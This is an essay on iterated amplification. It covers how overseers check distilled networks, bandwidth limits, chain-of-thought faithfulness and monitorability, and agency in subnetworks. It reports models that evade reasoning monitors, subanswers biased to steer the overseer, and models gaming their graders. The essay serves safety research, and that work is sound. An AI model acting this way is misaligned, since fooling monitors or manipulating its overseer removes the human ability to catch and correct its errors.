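# Iterated amplification after the first round: when a trained network answers every subquestion

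## The training loop and what answers each subquestion

Iterated amplification is a method for training an AI model to answer questions that are too hard for any one person to answer or check. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines the results. The next model learns to produce the combined answer directly, and the cycle repeats with this better model answering the easier questions. Paul Christiano developed the idea in essays from 2016 on. Many writers call it iterated distillation and amplification, or IDA, after its two steps.

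Iterated amplification is meant for tasks that lack a practical training signal, the labels or rewards from which a network learns. A program can compute the signal for a game of Go, and a person can provide it for sorting photographs. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks where neither works, such as designing a transit system or managing the security of a large computer network. Long-run outcomes would eventually show whether a transit system was any good, but training would be too slow if each data point took ten years. Proxies are quicker but riskier, because a system that maximises user-reported satisfaction may learn to manipulate its users into giving high ratings.

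A person can often still break such a task into parts. In the network example from OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), someone who cannot secure the whole network can still ask separately about attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two interact. At the lowest level, they can judge whether one line of a log file looks suspicious. Iterated amplification tries to build a training signal for the whole task from a person's ability to divide it and to judge the smallest pieces.

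### One round

Call the person the overseer, $H$, and the network that exists after $n$ rounds $A_n$ (the 2018 paper calls it $X$). A round has two halves. In amplification, $H$ receives a question, poses subquestions, gets an answer to each from a separate copy of $A_n$, and then writes an answer to the original question. The composite of $H$ and the copies is $\text{Amplify}(H, A_n)$, and the record it leaves (question, subquestions, subanswers, final answer) is a transcript. In distillation, the designers train a fast network $A_{n+1}$ to reproduce what the composite does, without the person and without the intermediate steps. Hence

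$$A_{n+1} = \text{Distill}(\text{Amplify}(H, A_n)).$$

Amplification produces better answers but takes more time and computation, because $H$ needs time and every subquestion needs a call to the network. Distillation reduces the time and computation needed, usually with some loss of quality. *My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020), an explainer that includes Christiano's own comments, explains that a round is therefore useful only if amplification gains more ability than distillation loses. The gain can be small. Christiano and colleagues argue that ten copies working together already provide a useful signal if they do 10% better than one copy alone, and that the copies can run one after another if the task does not divide neatly.

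The training questions must also include the subquestions. If $H$ will ask about construction costs in the next round, the network must have been trained on questions about them in this one. The designer has to assemble these questions, which may be hard for realistic tasks.

### Three rounds with two helpers

Suppose $H$ may ask two subquestions per question and, for counting only, that every network imitates its target perfectly. Let $A_0$ be a network that gives no useful answers. The question is which of two transit designs is better.

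In round one the helpers return noise, so $H$ ignores them and gives a personal judgement. $A_1$ therefore imitates one person thinking alone. In round two $H$ asks which design is more useful and which costs less. Two copies of $A_1$ answer, each as $H$ would have answered unaided, and $H$ weighs the results, so $A_2$ imitates a team of three. In round three $H$ can ask the same two subquestions, but $A_2$ now answers them. Its answer about cost is the one $H$ would have given after consulting two more people, one about construction and one about maintenance. $A_3$ therefore imitates a team of seven.

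| Model | What it learns to reproduce | People imitated | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A_0$ | nothing | 0 | 0 |
| $A_1$ | $H$ without useful help | 1 | 1 |
| $A_2$ | $H$ with two calls to $A_1$ | 3 | 2 |
| $A_3$ | $H$ with two calls to $A_2$ | 7 | 3 |
| $A_n$ | $H$ with two calls to $A_{n-1}$ | $2^n - 1$ | $n$ |

The general line follows from $P_{n+1} = 1 + 2P_n$ with $P_0 = 0$, where $P_n$ is the number of people that $A_n$ imitates. A reader's comment under Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a short introduction to the scheme, arrives at the same count with a rock in the role of $A_0$. With $k$ subquestions instead of two, the number is $(k^n - 1)/(k - 1)$, so ten helpers and five rounds already make 11,111 people. (Cotra's worked example starts with an $A_0$ that has already learned to imitate $H$, which shifts every index by one.)

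A node is any place in this tree where a person or a network answers a question. The seven-node tree of round three never runs as a process. $H$ makes two calls, so the transcript records three nodes, and the other four exist only in whatever $A_2$ learned in round two. As Christiano and colleagues point out, each iteration performs a single step of decomposition, and the trained network has no recursive structure of its own. It may well solve the task in a way that looks nothing like $H$'s decomposition, so "seven people" describes the answers $A_3$ ought to give rather than how it computes them.

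If the tree grows without end, the result is HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In *Humans consulting HCH*, Christiano imagines that Hugh has a question-answering machine that answers exactly as Hugh would if he had access to that same machine. So Hugh consults a copy of himself, who consults another copy, and so on. With perfect imitation, $A_n$ is HCH cut off after $n$ levels. Training can't reach the limit because each further level needs its own training process.

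### The person stays at the top

In Cotra's pseudocode, the same human $H$ appears in the recursion for every $n$, and only the calls below $H$ go to trained networks. Each round adds a new top level to the tree, with $H$ in it, and pushes everything older one level down. People often picture the scheme differently, with humans doing the first round and models supervising models from then on. Cotra's post somewhat encourages this reading, because in her example the whole system $\text{Amplify}(H, A_0)$ "takes over the role of H as the overseer". One reader took this literally and proposed correcting her pseudocode so that each round overwrites $H$ itself. Another correctly replied that $H$ is a human being and stays the same throughout, so every new model learns from an ordinary person who has access to the previous model.

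The helpers' training data does change. In round two, the helpers are networks that learned from an unaided person, while from round three on they learned from answers that other networks had helped produce.

There is a practical complication. A network needs far more worked answers than a person has time to write, so in the 2018 implementation $H$ did not produce the training data either. Christiano and colleagues trained a second network, the human predictor $H'$, to imitate $H$'s decisions: which subquestion to ask next, and what to answer once the subanswers are in. Four processes ran side by side:

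1. $H$ answered sampled questions with the help of $X$, and the system stored the transcripts.
2. $H'$ trained on those transcripts.
3. $\text{Amplify}(H', X)$ answered many more questions.
4. $X$ trained on the resulting pairs of question and answer.

So $X$ learned from $H'$, a network that imitated the overseer $H$ and used copies of $X$ to answer subquestions. Because $X$ kept changing, $H'$ kept receiving new kinds of subanswers, and the researchers had to update it throughout training. This setup needs relatively few queries to $H$ because $H'$ only has to learn how to split questions and combine subanswers. Between 6,000 and 24,000 queries were enough for each task. However, these were toy tasks, such as finding the shortest path in a graph, and a hard-coded algorithm played the role of $H$. On these tasks, $X$ learned almost as quickly as it would have from correct labels. The researchers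 expect realistic tasks to need many more queries. They also expect that a very capable $X$ might take over parts of $H$'s job, such as finding a useful subquestion.

### What AlphaGo Zero has and amplification lacks

Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) points out that the loop has the same structure as the training of AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that learned Go without any human games. The program learns two functions of the board: $p$, a quick guess at the move it will end up choosing, and $v$, an estimate of who will win. Before each move it runs 1,600 steps of tree search guided by both, which finds a better move than the quick guess alone. The program then trains $p$ to predict the outcome of the search. The improved $p$ makes the next search stronger, and the cycle can repeat until searching no longer changes the guess. Tree search is the amplification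 step, and training $p$ to predict its outcome is the distillation step. In iterated amplification, $H$ replaces the search by splitting questions and combining the answers.

But a game of Go has a winner even when both players move at random, and $v$ trains on that result. Iterated amplification has "no external objective", as Christiano and colleagues put it. The way $H$ combines subanswers implicitly defines what counts as a good answer, and this involves judgements of value as well as of fact. OpenAI says that expert iteration, the family of methods that includes AlphaGo Zero, reinforces an existing training signal, while amplification has to build one from scratch.

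Readers of the 2017 essay argued over how much this matters. One suggested that $A$ has its own contact with reality, because $H$ answers without a helper at the bottom of the tree. Someone replied that this is true when collecting training data but not during the amplification step, because a simulated game of Go still produces a winner, while a simulated consultation produces only more answers. Another reply in the thread included the concession that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general and more likely to be stable, which seems right. If $A_2$ is wrong about construction costs, no final score exposes the error, and in the bare scheme only $H$'s judgement of the subanswers can keep it out of the training data for $A_3$.

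The analogy is misleading in a second way. *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment* (AlexMennen, 2018) observes that people measure a Go program on a single axis and don't ask separately whether it is capable and whether it is aligned. For an assistant that gives advice on transit systems, people have to ask both questions.

### Variants of the loop

So far we have assumed that $A_{n+1}$ learns by imitation, predicting the answer that the amplified system gives. The amplified system can instead act as a grader. $A_{n+1}$ proposes an answer, $\text{Amplify}(H, A_n)$ examines it with the help of its copies and scores it, and reinforcement learning trains $A_{n+1}$ to give answers that score well. The 2018 paper used imitation in its experiments but suggests that many important applications would probably use a learned reward. In his comments on the 2020 explainer,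 Christiano calls maximising the overseer's approval his preferred approach to distillation. One advantage is that checking an answer can be easier than finding it, so a model trained on reward might find a proof that its graders can verify but would never have written.

HCH and the count of $2^n - 1$ people apply only to the imitation version. A model trained on reward gives whatever answer its grader rates highest, which may not be an answer any team of people would produce. The commenter on Cotra's post who supplied the count thought the imitation version was safe and the reward version unsafe, and asked for separate names for the two. He gave no reason for calling the imitation version safe beyond considering imitation safe in general, and that claim needs an argument when real networks are doing the imitating.

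Designers must also choose how many networks to train. Taken literally, the recursion describes a sequence $A_0, A_1, A_2, \dots$ of distinct models, each completed before it helps train the next, so designers can stop and examine $A_n$ first. But training a long sequence separately could multiply the compute required. The alternative is to train one network continuously while it also answers the subquestions. Christiano and colleagues did this with a slight delay. They answered subquestions using an average of $X$'s weights over a horizon of 1,000 training batches, because early trials suggested that this made training more stable. In comments on the explainer, Christiano describes the iteration as running in parallel with ordinary training and taking exactly as long. In this version, rounds have no clear boundaries, and the model helps produce its own training targets.

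### Where models call copies of themselves today

Parts of this loop now occur in ordinary machine-learning research. In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trained a single language model to delegate parts of a task to fresh copies of itself, which can delegate further. Every node in the resulting tree uses the same weights, and reinforcement learning rewards each node for solving its own task, with an optional bonus for the share of its immediate subtasks that succeed. On crafting puzzles, the maximum depth of the tree was 6 in training and 12 in evaluation. Subtasks on long documents had no perfect verifier, so another language model judged whether they succeeded.

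*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) comes closer to distillation. It fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 filtered transcripts in which a much larger model split up long texts and Qwen3-8B itself answered the subcalls. That amounts to one round with a model in $H$'s place. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) uses repeated rounds, training each generation of a model on earlier generations' planning solutions that passed a validation step. Such training is still less common than plain delegation. According to *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026), most recursive systems wrap a fixed scaffold around a frozen model. No person splits the questions in any of these experiments. The planning models also had an external check on whether an answer was valid, which the overseer of a transit design lacks.

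## What an overseer can still see in a later round

People who call iterated amplification overseeable can mean that $H$ can read every question and answer that passes between nodes, that $H$ can know how a node arrived at its answer, or that $H$ can derive the answer again from smaller steps, whatever the node actually did. All three hold in a tree made up entirely of people who each do a small job. When the nodes are trained networks, one can hold without the others.

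### Applying a permutation 16 times

One of the toy tasks from 2018 makes the difference countable. A permutation $\sigma$ sends each of 64 elements to some element, and never sends two to the same place. The network receives the full list and has to say where an element $x$ ends up after $k$ applications, written $\sigma^k(x)$. The hard-coded $H$ that Christiano and colleagues used splits an even number of applications into halves:

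$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^k(\sigma^k(x)).$$

$H$ can also ask where a single application sends an element. The system looks up the correct answer in the list, without calling the network.

Suppose someone writes out the whole tree for the question $\sigma^{16}(x)$. The top question splits into two $\sigma^8$ questions, which split into four $\sigma^4$ questions and then eight $\sigma^2$ questions. Each $\sigma^2$ question takes two look-ups, so the tree has $1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15$ splitting nodes and 16 look-ups. A patient reader could check all of them and find the first wrong line.

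With training, the exponent doubles each round. $H$ alone can compute $\sigma^2$, so $A_1$ learns $\sigma^2$, $A_2$ learns $\sigma^4$ and $A_3$ learns $\sigma^8$. In round four, $H$ receives the question $\sigma^{16}(5)$ and calls $A_3$ twice. The transcript might record that $\sigma^8(5)$ is 41, that $\sigma^8(41)$ is 12, and that the final answer is 12. It contains three of the 15 nodes and none of the look-ups.

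| What $H$ might want | In the written-out tree | In round four |
|---|---|---|
| To read what passes between nodes | 15 nodes and 16 look-ups | two calls and their answers |
| To know how a node got its answer | each node applied the halving rule | unknown for both calls to $A_3$ |
| To derive the answer again from smaller steps | the tree is the derivation | possible with older models, at extra cost |

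$H$ can read both messages in full and confirm that the second question uses the first answer. But if $A_3$ answered 41 when the correct answer was 40, the transcript would look just as consistent.

Nobody can see how a person arrived at a judgement either, but each person in the written-out tree does so little that a second person can repeat the work. $A_3$, by contrast, does the work of seven nodes in one call.

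### Why the network doesn't store the missing steps

Inspecting $A_3$ more closely may not reveal the 12 missing nodes, because the network need not follow $H$'s decomposition, which Christiano and colleagues describe as "discarded as an artifact of training". They consider this freedom an advantage, because solving the pieces separately can be much less efficient than considering the whole. Running the decomposition directly as a recursive algorithm was not efficient on any of their five tasks.

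The steps can disappear because $X$ learned from pairs of question and final answer, and any method that produces the right answers fits those pairs equally well. Suppose five applications of $\sigma$ bring element 5 back to itself. Then 16 applications give the same result as one, and a network that detects the loop can answer without computing $\sigma^8$. The network is well placed to find such shortcuts because it reads the whole list, which $H$ never does. It also had only six layers for reading the list and three for answering a question, too few to make 16 look-ups at one per layer.

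The closest evidence on what networks do instead comes from a related task. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to give the order of three or five objects after each of 100 reshufflings. Some models merged neighbouring reshufflings into pairs, then pairs into fours, doubling the length at each layer. Others first worked out whether the total number of swaps was even or odd, then computed whatever else they needed to find the order. The researchers found no sign of models carrying out the reshufflings one at a time from left to right.

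The doubling method looks a lot like $H$'s halving rule, so a network can end up close to a sensible decomposition, but this isn't guaranteed. Training runs that differed only in the order of the examples could produce networks with different methods. Both kinds of network were reliable up to roughly the sequence length they had trained on, but the ones that relied on even and odd were generally less accurate on longer sequences. An overseer who saw only correct answers to familiar questions couldn't have told the two kinds apart. The researchers distinguished them by probing and altering their internal activations.

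### Deriving the answer again with older models

$H$ has another option that doesn't require looking inside the network. If the designers keep the old models, $H$ can take an answer from $A_n$ and work it out again with the help of $A_{n-1}$. We call this re-expansion. For example, when $A_4$ answers that $\sigma^{16}(5)$ is 12, $H$ asks $A_3$ for the two halves and compares the result with 12.

This check takes only two calls, but it tests very little. $\text{Amplify}(H, A_3)$ is the system that $A_4$ learned to imitate, so agreement shows only that distillation copied it accurately on this question. If $A_3$ is wrong about $\sigma^8(5)$, then $A_4$ has probably learned the wrong result, and the check will reproduce the error.

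To get past $A_3$, $H$ has to expand each of $A_3$'s answers with $A_2$, then each of those with $A_1$, and so on. With $k$ calls per node and $d$ levels, the lowest level alone takes $k^d$ calls. $H$ has to split and combine at all $(k^d - 1)/(k - 1)$ nodes above it. This is the same as the earlier count of people, but $H$ now does everyone's work. For $\sigma^{16}$, with $k = 2$ and $d = 4$, this is the written-out tree again, with 15 nodes and 16 look-ups. With ten helpers and five levels, there are 11,111 nodes and 100,000 calls at the lowest level. At 15 minutes per node, $H$ would spend almost 70 forty-hour weeks checking one answer. The human predictor $H'$ could do it faster, but then the check depends on one more trained network.

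$H$ can stop expanding subquestions early. Expanding $j$ levels takes $k^j$ calls at the lowest level reached, and the answer then depends on $A_{n-j}$, including any faults it already had. For example, if $k = 2$ and $H$ expands two levels down from $A_4$, $H$ is trusting four answers from $A_2$.

Following disagreements helps $H$ find errors that distillation has just introduced, but not inherited ones. If $A_3$ gives one value for $\sigma^8(5)$ and $H$ with $A_2$ gets another, $H$ knows which branch to open next and can ignore the rest. But if the fault entered with $A_2$ and both $A_3$ and $A_4$ copied it, the upper levels all agree, and $H$ doesn't know where to look until $H$ happens to open the faulty answer from $A_2$. Finding an inherited error by re-expansion therefore takes much more work than finding a new one.

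Christiano seems to accept this dependence on earlier models. In a comment on *My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, he describes the overseer as a team of a human and an AI, because an unaided person "won't be able to understand what the AI is doing at all".

There are further limits:

- A complete re-expansion of $\sigma^{16}(5)$ establishes that 12 is right, but $A_4$ may still have used the loop shortcut, or a faulty version of it that fails on the next element.
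- The permutation task ends in look-ups that are always correct. A question about transit designs ends in thousands of unaided guesses about things like maintenance costs.
- When designers train one network continuously, there are no older models to consult unless someone has saved snapshots.
- If $A_n$ learned from reward rather than by imitation, $H$ may be able to check its answer but not to derive it again with $A_{n-1}$.

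### How much of each message H reads

In the scheme described so far, $H$ reads every message in full, but in some versions $H$ does not. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (William Saunders, 2018) points out that Christiano's writings contain two quite different overseers. A high-bandwidth overseer is a person who has between 15 minutes and a day to deal with an input and reads as much of it as time allows, including the results of subtasks. A low-bandwidth overseer may respond only to inputs from a limited, finite set, and passes anything larger on to other copies without looking at it.

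The limit on what an overseer can see is severe. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano feels fairly safe with an overseer who can receive $10^8$ different inputs and quite unsafe with one who can receive $10^{30}$. Saunders equates this range to phrases of two to seven words from a vocabulary of 10,000.

Such a limit is meant to guard against what Christiano calls an attack, a series of messages that makes a person stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the project. Adding more people doesn't help if they all read the same argument, but cutting the input into pieces too small to carry an argument might. A small set of possible inputs also makes it easier to test the overseer in advance. Christiano estimates that ten people each writing a query every 30 seconds would produce about two million a year. He suspects that a little deliberate searching would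 find attacks ten to a thousand times as often as random sampling, so covering the equivalent of $10^8$ random queries looks feasible. Saunders points out that one could even record the person's response to every possible input and replace the person with the resulting table.

Low bandwidth makes $H$ easier to inspect but limits what $H$ can notice. In the permutation example, a high-bandwidth $H$ who reads the whole list may notice that element 5 returns to itself after five applications. $H$ then knows that $\sigma^{16}(5)$ must equal $\sigma(5)$ and can check the answer 12 with one look-up. A low-bandwidth $H$ sees only 5, then 41, then 12. In the transit example, a high-bandwidth $H$ can read the full cost estimate and notice that it omits the price of land, while a low-bandwidth $H$ gets two totals and reports the lower one. But only the high-bandwidth $H$ can be manipulated by a passage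 on page 40 of the estimate.

Low bandwidth also removes judgements that people can make but not explain. Christiano gives the example of translation, which he credits to Wei Dai. If no translator is allowed to see the whole sentence, quality falls, and after enough rounds the system may know no French and recommend a dictionary. He thinks this is acceptable if the system learns to make good use of outside sources, including human translators.

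He is more optimistic about images. In a game he played, two debaters argued about the contents of a picture through ever simpler claims, until the judge could decide by looking at one pixel. He believes that the honest side wins quite easily. A commenter on Saunders's post replied that this works only where people can say what the difference is. Many people can tell two similar faces apart but can't name a feature that differs. This matters for oversight as well as for ability, because an $H$ who would have recognised a wrong answer at a glance can't do so from fragments.

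Some problems are hard to see at either bandwidth. Christiano imagines a question at one node about what the user wants, and a question at another about which behaviour is best according to those values. Each question looks harmless, but together they produce a system that optimises for an approximate model of the user's values. That model may be wrong, and the user may no longer be able to correct it. He concludes that being sensible is not enough and that $H$ needs to understand which ways of splitting a question have this effect.

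Saunders warns against automatically counting evidence for one version of iterated amplification as evidence for another. People tend to find the scheme plausible because they picture the high-bandwidth version, in which sensible humans read sensible reports. They then take Christiano's confidence in the scheme as further support, though it mostly concerns the low-bandwidth version.

### Whether written reasoning reopens the node

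Bandwidth limits how much of a message $H$ reads, but the message may have become more informative since 2018. Many current language models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. If $A_4$ did this for $\sigma^{16}(5)$, it could list all 16 applications, and $H$ could check each line with a look-up. $H$ would then have a full derivation without using any older model. The derivation would be valid even if the network had reached its answer in some other way. Researchers call written reasoning faithful when it also reflects how the network reached its answer.

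The evidence on faithfulness is mixed. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews several studies which found that models often follow a hint in the question without mentioning it in their reasoning. Others found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer, and that some models keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a test in which three reasoning models, which are trained to write at length before answering, were substantially more faithful than ordinary models, although the test used only one type of hint. This evidence is moderately encouraging for iterated amplification, because a model is most likely to need its written steps on hard questions.

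Even so, a reader who sees the reasoning can miss its errors. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), language models analysed code for security flaws, and a jury of three other models judged the analyses. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer, which is far more than $H$ would have. On the main model's analyses, it still matched the human labels in only 42% of cases, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 53%. Across three models, it marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. In one case it unanimously accepted a claimed overflow that could not happen, because the functions involved all stop reading at the same character. Two human experts with the same material agreed with each other moderately well, so part of the problem lies with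 the jury, but the result is still a serious concern for any plan to replace $H$ with a trained reader.

Training can also make the reasoning less informative. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that rewarding only correct outcomes gives a model no particular reason to keep its reasoning legible. If human raters see the reasoning, their preferences may also indirectly affect the reward. The same pressure arises in the reward version of amplification, where the next model learns to please an overseer. If that overseer reads the reasoning before giving a score, training favours reasoning that reads well.

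There are signs that models' reasoning is already becoming less useful to an overseer. The system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026), says that the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that the model could evade monitors of its reasoning under adversarial conditions, although the evidence comes largely from tests that instructed it to do so. The network's design may also matter, because Astra uses looped Transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly before producing a word. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) says that several safety experts worry less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until a model's reasoning steps are completely opaque.

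Distillation raises the same problem in a simpler form. If designers train $A_{n+1}$ only on questions and final answers, as in 2018, any written reasoning in the amplified system disappears along with the subquestions. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) gives some idea of the loss. Ferreira and colleagues compared small models that answer directly, models that write out their steps, and models that learned by distillation to replace the steps with a few internal states. They added a hint to each question, such as a user's guess at the answer, and tested whether a monitor could tell when the hint had changed the model's answer.

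In mathematics, the written steps helped show when a hint had changed the answer. In those cases, the final answer contradicted the last computed step 79% of the time, against 4% otherwise. A model that answers directly leaves no such contradiction to find. The advantage was small on a second set of maths problems, where a monitor trained on the models' text scored 0.89 with written steps and 0.87 with direct answers (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). It scored about 0.8 for the models with internal states. These results come from a single one-billion-parameter base model deliberately trained to follow hints, so they may not carry over to larger systems.

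Removing the written steps also lowered accuracy. Without a hint, the direct-answer model got 26% of the main set of maths problems right, and the model with written steps got 62%. Designers who want capable models therefore have a reason besides oversight to keep the reasoning.

Reading the models' written reasoning did not help the monitor on common-sense questions. When the hint had changed the chosen answer, the reasoning failed to mention that answer in only 26% of cases, compared with 7% otherwise. Ferreira and colleagues explain the difference by how tightly the answer constrains the reasoning. A sum has few valid derivations, while a common-sense answer has many plausible ones, so a model can supply one for whatever the hint suggests. A comparison of transit designs is closer to the common-sense case, since a competent writer could argue respectably for either design.

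## When the parts of the system are agents

How much an unseen step matters depends on what produced it. $A_3$ might underestimate construction costs by mistake, because it has misjudged the price of steel. Or it might give a low figure to get $H$ to choose the tram, in which case $H$ is dealing with an agent. The transcript may look the same in both cases.

An agent here is a system that chooses its outputs for their consequences, does so across many different situations, and takes account of consequences beyond the question it is answering. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) provides a test for the first condition by defining an agent roughly as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects on the world. A mouse that runs right because the cheese is usually there passes the test, since it would run left if it knew that someone had moved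 the cheese there. A rock that happens to block a pipe fails, since it would not change shape if the pipe were wider.

The same test works on the transit question. Suppose $H$ has always chosen the cheaper design, then starts choosing the more expensive one because the city has a grant to spend. The true costs don't change. If $A_3$'s estimate for the tram goes up when it learns of the new rule, $A_3$ was choosing the estimate for its effect on $H$.

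This test is harder to apply to frozen networks. Kenton and colleagues point out that a thermostat fails it, because the thermostat would behave the same way if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat and its designers together pass, because the designers would have built it differently. Similarly, the training process counts as an agent, but the finished network generally does not, because its weights no longer change. However, a network that reads text can adapt to a new rule without retraining if the question describes the rule. Iterated amplification also trains a new network every round, so a change in $H$'s rule can affect $A_4$ even if it had no effect on $A_3$.

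Three other kinds of system are easy to confuse with agents.

| System | How it picks an answer | Its cost estimate when $H$'s rule changes |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor | gives the answer its target would most likely give | changes only if the target's would |
| Myopic answerer | scores each candidate by a fixed standard, such as closeness to HCH's answer | stays the same if the standard does |
| Learned optimiser | searches internally for candidates that score well on some goal | depends on the goal |
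| Agent | favours the answer with the best further consequences | may change |

A myopic answerer can also be a learned optimiser if it searches hard for the answer closest to HCH's, but that does not make it an agent.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) gives an example of what myopia rules out. In amplification, the same network answers $H$'s subquestions and learns to predict $H$'s final answers. A network that took account of consequences could therefore make its own training easier by giving $H$ simple, less useful subanswers, because $H$'s final answers would then be easier to predict. A myopic network compares its cost estimate only with the right kind of cost estimate and ignores what $H$ does next.

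### A faithful copy of a person

$A_1$ imitates $H$ answering alone, and $H$ is already an agent. A planner who loves trams might bias a cost estimate after hearing how the city will use it, and a faithful imitation of that planner would do the same. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) suggest in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that predicting people may even require something like human judgement inside the network, including internal motives. Hubinger doubts that prediction and optimisation separate cleanly, because a model that can output the best action for someone has to work out that action somehow.

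The system contains agents from the first round on, and the ideal tree, HCH, consists entirely of agents. Designers can at least pick $H$, train $H$ and tell $H$ how to behave. The hope for the imitation version is that all the optimisation in the tree comes from people they chose in this way.

Hubinger shows that the reward version has a different limit, an ideal tree that alternates people with trained models. Each model maximises the approval of a person who is consulting the next older model, which maximises the approval of someone further down. This tree is much harder to vouch for, because each model in it may learn to game its own grader. The designers can get HCH back by having the person score each answer by how close it is to what they would have said before seeing it. But that gives up the main attraction of reward, which was that a person can recognise a better answer than they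 could have written.

### Answers without a search, and networks that search

A network that has learned only the answers is at the other extreme. Hubinger and colleagues define optimisers by their internal workings, so a table that stores a separate output for every input cannot be one, however good its outputs are. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser either, because its designer did the searching for a shape that would work. If $A_3$ had only stored where eight applications of one particular permutation send each element, no change in $H$'s plans would alter its answers.

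Real networks can't store answers to every question $H$ might ask, and a search can be a compact substitute. Hubinger and colleagues describe the trade-off with a toy model. Training has a total of $P$ bits of optimisation to spend, where one bit halves the set of remaining candidates. The questions fall into $N$ kinds, each needing a completely different approach. Training can spend its bits on tuning the network for each kind directly, or it can spend $f(x)$ of them on a network that does $x$ bits of searching itself whenever it meets a question. The best choice is

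$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x\right].$$

Direct tuning must be divided among all $N$ kinds of question, but the network can use its full search on each. If $P = 10{,}000$ and $f(x) = x^2$, then $x^* = N/2$. With 10 kinds of question, the network's own search supplies 5 of roughly 1,000 bits per question. With 100 kinds it supplies 50 of 125, and with 200 kinds it supplies all 100. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model makes many questionable assumptions, but the trend toward more search as the kinds of question multiply seems plausible. That trend is awkward for iterated amplification, which needs a network that can handle whatever subquestion $H$ thinks of.

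Distillation is meant to produce a fast network, and Hubinger and colleagues expect pressure for speed to favour ready-made rules over search, which would make a learned optimiser less likely. But they also expect search to be easier for a network that can store intermediate results. By that argument, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering is more likely to be a learned optimiser than the small networks of 2018 were.

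The danger is that the network searches for the wrong thing. If designers train a network to find the door in a maze, and every door in training is red, a network that looks for doors and one that looks for red objects score equally well. In a building with blue doors, the second will navigate competently to the nearest red object. In amplification, a network could similarly search for the answer $H$ will accept instead of the answer $H$ would reach on reflection. The two agree on every question that $H$ judges well, but could differ on others.

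Chess offers the best evidence that distillation can produce a network that looks ahead. The network in the program Leela Chess Zero, like AlphaGo Zero's, learns to predict the outcome of a tree search, so it is a distilled search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched off the external search and examined what the network did in a single pass. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not.

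For each puzzle, they made a small change to the position, ran the network on it, and copied the internal values for one square into the network's run on the original position. The landing square of the third move, which is the player's next move after the opponent's reply, was unusually important. In one of the later layers, overwriting it lowered the odds of the correct first move by an amount that would take a 50% probability to 13%. Overwriting the most influential of the other 61 squares, which exclude the changed square and the first move's landing square, would on average have taken it only to about 37%. A simple probe could also read the third move from the network's internal values with 92% accuracy. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than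 one line of play, though this varies a lot with the position.

The network's look-ahead did not always decide its move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that the network ranked highest after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, a middle layer had found the winning move but the final output was a different one, often a quiet move in place of a sacrifice. The look-ahead was working normally, but late layers increasingly favoured safe play. When the researchers pushed the network away from this preference, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. The tree search that the network had learned from would have put almost all its weight on the right move, so it was not the source of the errors.

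Leela's network is not an agent by the definition above. It looks ahead to future positions on the board, but there is no sign that it chooses moves for their effect on anything else, such as its next round of training. It may not fully qualify as a learned optimiser either, since Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead but no explicit goal that it serves. The network does show that training on the results of a search can produce a network that runs its own search, along with heuristics that sometimes override it. So an overseer who found a well-behaved search inside $A_n$ could not assume that the search determined $A_n$'s answers.

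### A goal that no node has

A whole can also pursue a goal that none of its parts pursues. Kenton and colleagues analyse a common design in reinforcement learning with two parts, an actor and a critic. The critic predicts the reward $R$ for each possible action, and the actor takes whichever action the critic rates highest. If $Q(a)$ is the prediction for the chosen action $a$, the critic minimises

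$$\big(R - Q(a)\big)^2.$$

The critic is trained only to predict rewards accurately, whether they are high or low. The actor is trained only to get a high number from the critic and doesn't respond directly to changes in the world. Yet together they optimize for high rewards. If someone changes what the actions do, the critic's predictions change, and then the actor's choices do too.

Christiano noticed that a reasonable-looking diagram can mislead a safety analysis if it treats only the critic as an agent. Such a diagram implies that the system has no incentive to influence the reward, and Kenton and colleagues agree that this conclusion is wrong.

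Subquestions can easily form the same arrangement. Suppose one node predicts how many passengers each transit design would attract, and another picks the design with the highest prediction. Each node answers a modest question, but together they maximise predicted passenger numbers, possibly at the expense of everyone who lives beside the track. In the first round where this happens, $H$ can see both messages and object. After distillation, a single network answers "which design?" directly, and the goal that was spread over two nodes may now be contained in one. This makes it harder to infer anything about the whole system from the good behaviour of its parts, which is a separate problem from whether aligned parts make an aligned whole.

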